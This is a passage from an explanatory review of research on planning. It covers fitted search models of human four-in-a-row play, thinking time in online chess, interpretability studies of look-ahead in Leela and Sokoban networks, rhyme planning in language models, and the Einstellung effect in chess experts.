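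*V*(*s*) = *V*<sub>centre</sub>(*s*) + *c*<sub>B</sub> Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>i</sub>(Black) − *c*<sub>W</sub> Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>i</sub>(White) + ε.

Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is how many patterns of type *i* a side has, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that pattern. The factors *c*<sub>B</sub> and *c*<sub>W</sub> let patterns count differently for the side about to move, because you can complete a three and win immediately on your own turn, but your opponent can block it on theirs. The last term, ε, is random noise.

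The model refines this quick judgement with best-first search, which always explores the line that currently looks best:

1. Before searching, the model drops each pattern on the board with a fixed probability. It then ignores that pattern for the whole search, like a player who overlooks a threat.
2. It evaluates the position after every legal move and discards (prunes) moves that look much worse than the best one.
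3. It goes to the end of the principal variation and does the same with the moves available there.
4. It passes the new values back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its own best move.
5. It stops with a fixed probability, or else returns to step 3. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest value.

Suppose Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first and finds a reply for White that lowers the move's value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model explores it next. The model therefore searches some lines much further than others, and it can miss a win by pruning the winning move too early.

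### From moves to a depth

The model has ten adjustable parameters, including the feature weights, the pruning threshold, and the probabilities of stopping and of overlooking a pattern. To fit them to a player, van Opheusden and colleagues simulated the model many times in the positions the player had faced and looked for the values that made the player's actual moves most likely.

*Planning depth* here is the length of the principal variation in the fitted model's search tree, averaged over ten simulated moves in each of 5,482 positions from games between people. This average describes a player's general tendency and doesn't measure how far the player looked ahead on a particular move. It depends mostly on the stopping probability, so a "deep" player is roughly one whose moves resemble those of a model that searches for longer.

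The estimated depth for most players was 4 to 6 plies, more than they reported. These estimates shouldn't be taken literally, because noise builds up along each line and makes the model's planning of later moves imprecise. The model also often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. Adding a rule that ends the search once the choice is unlikely to change lowered the estimates. Differences between players or sessions are therefore more meaningful than the depths themselves.

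### Does the model predict anything else?

A model with ten parameters can fit many sets of moves, so it needs to predict data it was not fitted to. Forty people played each other without a time limit. The researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of each person's moves and used it to predict the rest. It predicted the exact square 41 per cent of the time, far above chance. When another group chose between two moves in deliberately difficult positions, the model predicted 59 per cent of their choices, against 50 per cent for guessing.

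The model also predicted that players would take longer on moves where it built a larger search tree. The correlation averaged 0.35, so the prediction explained about 12 per cent of the variation in a typical player's thinking times.

Eye movements provide more specific evidence. Ten players tended to look at the squares that the model visited during its search, with an average correlation of 0.54. The correlation was strongest for the first move of the principal variation but was still detectable for the seventh. This suggests that the players were considering future moves. However, a square several plies into a good line often also belongs to an important pattern, and a player might look at it for that reason alone.

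The researchers also compared the model with 22 alternatives. Removing the search made the model's predictions worse. In one position, the version without search chose a losing move, while the full model found a move that draws through a forced sequence of ten moves.

### What improves with practice

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Another thirty played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The table shows the overall change in each experiment. Van Opheusden and colleagues report the 90-point rating gain directly, and the other changes are calculated from the fitted trends.

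| | From session 1 to session 5 | From 5 to 20 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated depth, in plies | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Patterns overlooked, in percentage points | −5 | +4 |
| Playing strength, in Elo points | +90 | −30 (not statistically reliable) |

Of the 90 points that players gained with practice, van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Slightly worse feature weights reduced the gain by about 7 points, and the remaining 15 or so are unexplained. Players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they didn't search more deeply by taking longer.

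Data from a mobile app showed a similar pattern. Among 1,000 users who had each played at least 100 games, estimated depth rose by almost one ply over those games. Their feature weights also improved, perhaps because their initial weights were worse than the laboratory players'. But 100 games is very little practice by chess standards, so both studies cover only early learning.

The time-limit experiment was meant to check the depth measure, since players with more time should search further. Estimated depth did rise with more time, but the players didn't play any better. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

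The numbers are consistent with this explanation. At the rates from the practice experiment, an extra 0.6 plies should add about 20 points, and overlooking 4 percentage points more patterns should subtract almost 40. The expected net effect is a loss of a little under 20 points, well within the uncertainty of the observed change. But it is unclear why anyone would overlook more with more time. Either longer thinking makes attention wander, or some other change in play shows up in the model as a mixture of deeper search and more oversights.

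### When a pattern passes for depth

The model's main weakness is that it includes only the patterns its designers chose. Suppose a player learns from experience that a certain triangle of three pieces often leads to two threats at once, and starts making triangles without calculating anything. A model with no triangle feature can reproduce these moves only by searching far enough ahead to find the threats. Its estimate of the player's planning depth would then increase, even though the player had only learned a pattern.

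Van Opheusden and colleagues reply that the fitting procedure doesn't confuse depth with the weights of features already in the model. They also found that stronger players had greater estimated depth under every alternative model that allowed the comparison, including one with a triangle feature. They concede that they can't rule out other features, but say they have no evidence that adding any would change the main result.

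This reply only partly helps. The worry is about features outside the model, so it doesn't help much that the procedure handles the ones inside it. The alternative models are more relevant, but most of them change details of the same basic design.

Another study shows how much the model leaves out. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained networks on nearly 10 million games from the app to predict people's moves. Their networks receive a board and give each empty square a probability in a single pass, with no search program. The best one gave the move a person actually played a typical probability of about 15 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for the search model. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.)

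Kuperwajs and colleagues then used the network to look for what the model was missing. They added an opening bias, new features and a better account of overlooked moves, but one of the extended models closed only about a tenth of the gap. People's moves therefore contain many regularities that the search model doesn't capture, and some of them could be wrongly attributed to depth when the model is fitted.

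#### Recognition may make search faster

Even if players search more deeply, they may do so because they recognise patterns better. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had completed the practice sessions and 19 who had never played, then asked them to rebuild the board. The experienced players missed fewer pieces and were better at reproducing the patterns that matter in the game. In one example, 84 per cent of them rebuilt a row of three, compared with 42 per cent of the beginners.

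The experienced players took longer overall, which may explain some of their accuracy, but they rebuilt the important patterns more accurately in the same amount of time. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who see these patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions per second and so search further. Gobet's SEARCH model makes a similar prediction for chess. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* adds that experts may search through templates as well as individual moves, which would let them search further with each step.

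Gobet has long argued that recognition is important, but he accepts the main finding of the four-in-a-row study. In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) write that it shows players searching more deeply as they improve. They also describe the game as "relatively simple". Four-in-a-row has far fewer patterns to learn than chess, so players have less room to improve at recognition. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess and Go.

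### Do players think longer where it pays?

Response times can also be informative without a fitted model of each player. If players use their time to search, they should spend more of it in positions where search leads to a better move. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 12.5 million online games.

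For each position, they used Stockfish to find the best move after a search of one ply and after a search of 15. They define the benefit of computation as

Δ*U* = *U*(*m*<sub>deep</sub>) − *U*(*m*<sub>shallow</sub>),

where *m*<sub>deep</sub> and *m*<sub>shallow</sub> are the moves chosen by the two searches, and *U* is the chance of winning after a move, as judged by the deep search. In the mate in two, suppose the shallow search picks the greedy knight check, which gives White a 90 per cent chance of winning. The deep search finds the queen sacrifice, which wins by force, so the benefit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

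Players thought longer when the benefit was greater, at all 11 time settings. Average thinking time was about 6.7 seconds longer at a benefit of 0.4 than at zero in ten-minute games, and about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit a little more closely.

Players can't know the exact benefit of thinking before they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the shallow evaluations as uncertain. The expected benefit is high when several moves look similarly good and deeper search could change their order. It predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players even spent longer on positions where the deep search confirmed the first choice, if that choice had initially looked uncertain.

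These results suggest that players direct their thinking to where it is useful, but they don't show what the thinking consists of. A player may recognise that a position looks dangerous and slow down before calculating anything. Russek and colleagues make no claim about the process. Their measure shows that people know when to search but doesn't estimate depth, so it complements the fitted model, which is meant to estimate how far they search.

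### One step ahead in a new game

People may search much less when a game is completely new to them. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 121 board games by varying the board, the rules and the winning condition. In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other, each game only once.

Collins and colleagues compared the players' moves with three models. The "Intuitive Gamer" looks one step ahead and favors moves that advance its own line or block the opponent's. The "Expert Gamer", adapted from models like that of van Opheusden and colleagues, searches about five plies deep and uses a more sophisticated evaluation of positions. The "Random Gamer" picks legal moves at random.

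The one-step model predicted people's moves best. Over 9,892 moves, the probability it gave to the move a person played was, on a geometric average, about 1.7 times the deep model's. It was also the best model for about 90 per cent of the games. The deep model did better in some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses, and caught up towards the end of play, when fewer moves were left to consider.

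This doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate of around five plies for players in their first session of four-in-a-row, because those players had a whole session to learn one game, whereas people in the new study were playing each game for the first time. The new study's two models also evaluate positions differently, so depth alone doesn't explain the deep model's failure. Still, the results are a warning that a model can attribute several plies of planning to beginners when a simpler model might describe their play just as well.

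Collins and colleagues also asked people to judge how fair a game would be before playing it. The model that best matched their judgments simulates about six complete games, choosing each move by looking just one step ahead. Someone who thinks this way follows a possible game to its end without building a deep tree of alternatives, so search depth doesn't capture every way people think ahead.

### Fitting the model to AI agents

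Four-in-a-row is also useful for comparing people with AI systems, because a small network can learn to play it. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, trained AlphaZero agents on the game. Planning depth and the quality of the agents' evaluations both increased during training, but policy quality contributed most to their strength, and depth mattered less late in training. AlphaZero uses explicit search, so these agents were known to plan.

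Fitting the human model to an AI agent's moves is harder. Topping, who worked with Zheng, reports that the fitted parameters varied widely between agents and didn't resemble human values. They varied less and were closer to human values when the agents had also learned from some human experience. The fitting procedure produces ten parameter values for any player, but they describe how the player thinks only if the model roughly matches how the player works.

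Some evidence suggests that AlphaZero agents don't recognise the same patterns as people. According to *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* (2024), agents that played four-in-a-row well still failed 93 per cent of a set of puzzles and had not learned some important human-like features. Adding a value function based on human play improved their accuracy on the puzzles by 15 per cent. If an agent relies on different features, the human model can fit its moves in only a few other ways, one of which is to estimate a greater planning depth.

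Depth estimates would be most misleading for a network that plays without search but has learned to imitate an engine that searches six plies ahead. The fitted model could give an estimate of six plies even if the network only recognised patterns.

Thinking times can't help with such a network, since it does the same amount of computation for every move. Researchers could test whether a reasoning model writes more when Δ*U* is larger, as Russek and colleagues tested whether people think longer. But as with people, a positive result would show only that the model recognises when thinking is useful.

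### What would make the estimate trustworthy?

The most important test is to fit the model to agents whose true search depth is known. Van Opheusden and colleagues checked that repeated fits gave similar answers, but they did not simulate players with known parameters to test whether the fitting procedure recovered them, because they thought it would take too much computation. A single fit took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

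Researchers could test a depth estimate on programs built to search exactly one, three, five or seven plies ahead, some of which use patterns that the model lacks. A good estimate would increase with the true depth and stay the same when only the patterns change. The test should also include shallow networks trained to copy each program's moves. If a copy gets the same depth estimate as the original, the estimate reflects only the moves and can't show how the player found them.

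A similar check is possible with people. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* (2022), participants looked for winning moves and could try out moves on a separate board before committing to one, which made part of their search visible. They tried only a limited number of moves and often focused so much on following up their own last move that they missed the opponent's winning replies. Researchers could fit the model to these players' final choices and compare the estimated depth with the lines they had tried, although the extra board may change how people search.

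The search model also needs to be tested against stronger alternatives. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that tree search has become the main framework for modelling human planning. A model built on this framework assumes a tree, so fitting it can show how large the tree is but not whether there is one. Van Opheusden and colleagues did test a version without search, but it had the same five features as the full model, which made it easy to outperform. A fairer comparison would use a model with many more patterns and no look-ahead.

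The network trained on the app's games has learned the patterns, but with 80 hidden layers it may also have learned some look-ahead. A much shallower network would be a better choice. Researchers could find positions where the shallower network and the search model predict different moves and check which prediction matches the player's move, especially in positions with unfamiliar patterns and a win several plies away.

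## Can planning be found inside a neural network?

Researchers can record every number a neural network computes while choosing a move, change some of those numbers, and rerun the same position with everything else unchanged. They can't do this with a grandmaster, because a grandmaster remembers a position after seeing it once, and researchers can't remove a single thought to see whether the choice would change.

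Most of the evidence comes from probes and *activation patching*. Probes, which Lomasov and colleagues used in their Chess960 study, show what information the network's internal activity contains. In patching, researchers copy part of that activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes, which shows whether the network's choice depends on that information.

### Choosing the puzzles

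Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without search. Their version has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

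The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a principal variation of at least three plies. To remove the easy ones, they dropped every puzzle in which a tiny chess network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

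Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela ever looks ahead, not how often, so they reasonably selected puzzles that favour look-ahead. But a puzzle that a tiny network fails to solve may still match a pattern that a network 280 times larger has learned, so the selection may have removed only the simple patterns.

It also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. Most of the effects described below are weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

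### Changing one square at a time

Patching requires two boards that look alike but have different best moves. Jenner and colleagues made small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept a change if Leela no longer rated the winning move highly but the tiny network's rating of it hardly changed. Moving Black's queen to b7, where it guards f7, is this kind of change to the mate in two from the first section.

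The researchers ran Leela on both boards. Then they reran it on the original board, but replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the corresponding activity from the altered board. If the winning move became much less likely, Leela's choice had depended on information in the activity they replaced.

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, since it was the only difference between the boards. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the network's output is read from there. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third ply became important. In the mate in two, that square is f7, where the knight gives mate.

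Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, defined as log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. Patching the third ply's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. That drop averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

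This shows that the activity on a square like f7 matters, but it doesn't show what that activity represents. It could represent the knight's arrival, or only that no Black piece guards the square, which a club player can check as part of a learned pattern.

The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even when it differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

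### Following the information between squares

Leela moves information between squares through *attention heads*. It has 360 of them, 24 in each layer. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, or 4,096 weights in total.

Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one by one, and one head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. It often carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first move's landing square, or "backward in time", as they put it. Setting the single weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

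Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If Leela computes what the third ply achieves, these heads should carry information from the landing square to the squares the piece would attack from there.

To test this, they blocked information leaving the third ply's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that moves there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that Leela could still represent the move. In a smothered mate, this would be like hiding what a knight on f7 attacks without hiding that the knight can get there. They tested only puzzles with lines longer than three plies, and the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had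 little effect.

This is the study's best evidence against simple recall. A network that had only stored "queen to g8, then knight to f7" would not need to compute what the knight attacks from f7. A more elaborate pattern detector might use the same heads to check that f7 is a knight's move away from the king. But a detector that checks where the knight can land, whether it is safe there and what it would attack is working out part of a future position.

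### Reading the next move from the activity

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third ply's landing square. It receives the landing square of the first move and gives every square *y* a probability according to

Pr(*y*) ∝ exp(**h**<sub>*y*</sub><sup>⊤</sup> *U*<sup>⊤</sup> *V* **h**<sub>1</sub>).

Here **h**<sub>*y*</sub> is the list of numbers for square *y*, **h**<sub>1</sub> is the list for the first move's landing square, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. The formula scores how strongly two squares are connected, much as an attention head does. A similar probe then finds the square the piece comes from.

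The probe used the activity after layer 12 to identify the best move two turns ahead, with 92 per cent accuracy on puzzles outside its training data. This figure applies only to puzzles that have one clear line and that Leela solves, so it doesn't estimate how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

A probe can also learn to solve the problem by itself, in which case its success is little evidence about the network. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess. There the probe was only 15 per cent accurate, so the information it used in the trained network must have come mostly from Leela's training.

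But comparing Leela with the random copy can't show that Leela had worked out the move. A trained network also represents which squares are attacked and defended, and a probe might combine these facts into a good guess. A stricter control would be a network that has learned chess but is too weak to solve the puzzles. If the probe did almost as well on that network, knowledge of attacks and defences would be enough to explain the probe's success.

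### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. The seventh is the winning side's fourth move. The evidence for the fifth ply is fairly good, since patching its landing square affected Leela's choice of move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh is weaker, since patching had only small effects and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

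The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The fifth ply's landing square mattered most when the third and fourth plies both landed on a different square, as when one side sacrifices a piece and the other takes it. It hardly mattered when the fourth and fifth plies landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 followed a similar pattern at different depths. That head was also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more important in puzzles that don't.

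These results could reflect either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate the two. The network uses the same head for the third and fifth plies, which suggests a general procedure for following a line, since it isn't obvious why separately memorised patterns would share a head. But the procedure works best after a sacrifice and works differently before a checkmate, so it may instead be a set of specialised tactical patterns.

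### Does Leela compare its options?

Planning requires comparing lines, and Cruz tested whether Leela does this, which Jenner and colleagues had not. From more than 4 million puzzles, Cruz selected 609 in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and each move had a fairly clear continuation. Patching the third ply's landing square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

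The experiment suggests that Leela represents two lines and that each affects its own first move. It doesn't show that any part of the network weighs one line against the other. A player who compares lines would favour one move more after finding a problem with the other, but Leela's move probabilities could shift the same way without any comparison. They have to add up to 100 per cent, so when two moves share most of the total, anything that lowers one automatically raises the other.

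A separate weighing step may not be necessary. If each move's score reflects what the move leads to, choosing the highest score already compares the outcomes. The important question is whether the scores reflect outcomes.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They split its activity into *features*, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable thing, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, and by less than 2 per cent when Leela clearly preferred one move.

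Leela therefore seems to assess its top candidates largely separately and in parallel. Its design encourages this, because it computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. We would expect low overlap whether the scores come from look-ahead or recognition.

In one example from Lin and colleagues, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 29 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a pawn capture. When they switched off the feature that registers White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91 per cent. A player who compared the outcomes of the two moves would choose checkmate, which suggests that Leela was not comparing them.

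Yet Leela's score for the queen move did depend partly on the move's consequences. When researchers altered the network's internal activity so that Black's rook appeared to defend h7, the probability of the queen move fell from 29 to 9 per cent. Leela's scores seem to reflect both a move's consequences and other cues, some of them irrelevant. Its later layers can even override a correct solution (see the next section).

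### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Guez and colleagues' Sokoban network, which solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind and asked whether it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

Researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the player's movements. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes did far better than probes given only the board.

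The routes grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. Because the represented route improved during the wait, it is less likely that such a network uses waiting time only to take in the layout, a possibility raised in an earlier section.

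In some examples, the network dropped a route that turned out to be blocked and found a longer one. It also adapted when the researchers made walls appear or disappear. These are individual examples, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how reliably it does so.

#### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan controls behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then added signals meaning "never" to its activity for squares along the short route, and a signal for the first step of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random signals of similar strength.

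| Layer changed | Player's route: probe signals (%) | Player's route: random signals (%) | Box's route: probe signals (%) | Box's route: random signals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe signals worked much more often than random signals, though random signals sometimes worked too, so disturbing the network can be enough to make it take the longer route. With the probe signals, the researchers supplied only the first step of the new route, and the network had to work out the rest and still solve the puzzle. This is hard to explain unless the activity that the probes read is part of a plan the network uses.

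#### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights of such a network construct its plans. The network stores its routes in *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square. A high number in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. Certain weights extend a route from one square to the next. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another route can take over.

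If two routes are available for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, only one route was still active after a few steps. After they cut the connections between the competing channels, both stayed active.

Erasing what the network had stored in the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels it solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

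The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. Memorised layouts can't plausibly explain this, because the network had never seen a board that size.

But the network compares routes crudely. It extends each route a few squares at a time and usually chooses the shorter one because it connects first. The network therefore tends to choose short routes without computing their length, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. This still counts as planning by the definition in the first section, because the network computes where different actions lead and uses the result to choose between them. It is much simpler than the planning chess requires, since a Sokoban player has no opponent and each part of the board corresponds to one part of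 the network.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one word at a time, but a poem can require them to prepare for a word that comes much later. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their main example, as described in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model had to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

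Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that in a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

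Finding a future word in a model's activity is not enough to show planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model counting by twos (0, 2, 4, 6). A probe could predict many of its future numbers, although the task requires no plan. They propose that, to count as planning, the representation must cause the model to write the later word and must shape the words in between so that the later word fits.

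They found both in a simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model Qwen3 14B has to write "an" before "accountant". Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. This is planning in a very modest sense, because the model looks only one word past the next.

Couplets were harder for the Qwen3 models. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound, the larger models used a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but they didn't make it easier to end the line on the new rhyme.

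#### Represented but not used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing with patching in three families of openly available models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did.

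Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, and patching that word did change their rhymes. The information at the line break was therefore real but had almost no influence on their choice of rhyme. A study that used only probes would have found signs of planning at the line break in all three models. The patching experiment used just five pairs of prompts, so the 63 per cent figure is imprecise, but the difference between the models is very large.

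Jacopin looked for the same effect in four small models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Strengthening a rhyme word's features at the line break made the model write that word as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. Another test replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin sees these results as a limit on where the earlier result applies, not as a refutation of it.

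#### Evidence in the other direction

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the models' internal activity at the end of the first line, usually on its last word, to push them towards a different rhyme. In nearly all the models, this worked about as often as the model rhymed correctly on its own. Gemma 2 9B would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

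The researchers then removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. When a line had been written after a push toward a new rhyme, the model completed it with that rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their original rhyme. The remaining words had evidently led up to the rhyme.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, but they kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they measured whether the wording helped, and the push may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues measured the wording's effect without that push.

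Part of Maar and colleagues' result also has a simpler explanation. Changing the activity on the last word of the first line is similar to replacing the word that the model has to rhyme with. A model could look back at that word as it writes each word of the next line, without having chosen an ending in advance. The required rhyme would still influence the middle of the line, but the model wouldn't be carrying out a plan for a particular word.

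None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026. Several found more signs of planning in larger models, so the negative results from small models are weak evidence about whether current systems plan.

### Grades of evidence

These experiments support claims of different strength, and "the network plans" is too vague to cover them all. It would be clearer to report which of four grades the evidence reaches:

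1. **Future moves represented.** A probe can read later moves from the network's activity, and does much better than on suitable control networks.
2. **Causally used.** Changing the represented future changes the present choice in the predicted direction, while similar changes elsewhere don't.
3. **Alternatives compared.** The network represents where at least two options lead, and its choice switches when one of those outcomes gets better or worse.
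4. **Plan revised.** When the situation changes, the represented plan changes to suit it, and the behaviour follows.

| | Represented | Causally used | Alternatives compared | Plan revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, between routes | Yes, in examples |
| Leela | Yes, but weak by the seventh ply | Yes, in selected puzzles | Two lines represented, comparison uncertain | Not tested |
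| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | In about half of poems | Yes | Two candidate words, comparison not shown | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B, rhymes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, rhymes | Yes | Not at the line break | Not tested | Not tested |

Learned look-ahead requires the second grade, and planning as defined in the first section requires the third. The fourth goes beyond that definition but helps distinguish a plan from a memorised sequence.

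Failing to reach a grade is weaker evidence than reaching it, because researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network. In Taufeeque and colleagues' comparison, interventions based on probes changed the player's next move only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for interventions on the channels. The probes had picked up activity that was merely correlated with the plan.

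Networks can also store the same information in several places. In the mate-in-one example, Lin and colleagues blocked three features from registering that White's bishop supports the queen on h7. The probability of the mate fell only from 29 to 23 per cent, but it fell below 1 per cent when they pushed against the same features much harder. The milder test alone would have suggested that the bishop hardly mattered.

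For Leela, the most useful next step would be to test the fourth grade. Leela has no memory of earlier moves, so it can't revise a plan as a person does during a game. But researchers could change the board and check whether the line the probe reads changes too. Jenner and colleagues already had the altered boards needed for this test.

In the mate in two, the probe should first find the knight's move to f7. With Black's queen on b7, that move no longer gives mate. If the probe still finds it, Leela has probably matched a familiar pattern to a stored continuation. If Leela is looking ahead, the probe should find the continuation of whichever move Leela now prefers. The test would be more convincing on boards with pieces on unusual squares, where Leela is less likely to have a stored continuation for the new move too.

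## What happens when a familiar pattern points to the wrong move?

In most chess positions, recognition and calculation lead to the same move. In a *conflict position*, a familiar pattern points to one move and calculation to a better one. A player who makes the familiar move has probably relied on the pattern. Making the better move shows that the player overcame the pattern, though not necessarily by calculating.

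### A shorter mate that experts missed

Psychologists call the pull of a familiar solution the *Einstellung effect*, after a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. After five practice problems with the same long solution, most people kept using it on problems that also had a much shorter one. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the practice problems.

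Bilalić and colleagues made a chess version. It needed no practice problems, because strong players already know the smothered mate. White could force this mate in five moves, the last two being the queen sacrifice and knight move shown in the first section. But White also had a less familiar mate in three. It starts with the same queen check, but the queen then moves to h6 and threatens mate on two squares.

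The researchers asked players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Those who missed the shorter mate then saw the position again with Black's bishop on h5, where it guards f7 and prevents the smothered mate. A group of weaker players saw only this second version, and their results show how hard the shorter mate is to find without the distraction.

| Level (average rating) | Players | Found the shorter mate, smothered mate available (%) | Found the shorter mate, smothered mate blocked (%) |
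|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (2554) | 6 | 100 | not tested |
| International masters (2443) | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Masters (2305) | 11 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate masters (2129) | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A (1895) | 8 | not tested | 63 |
| Class B (1677) | 8 | not tested | 13 |
| Class C (1506) | 8 | not tested | 0 |

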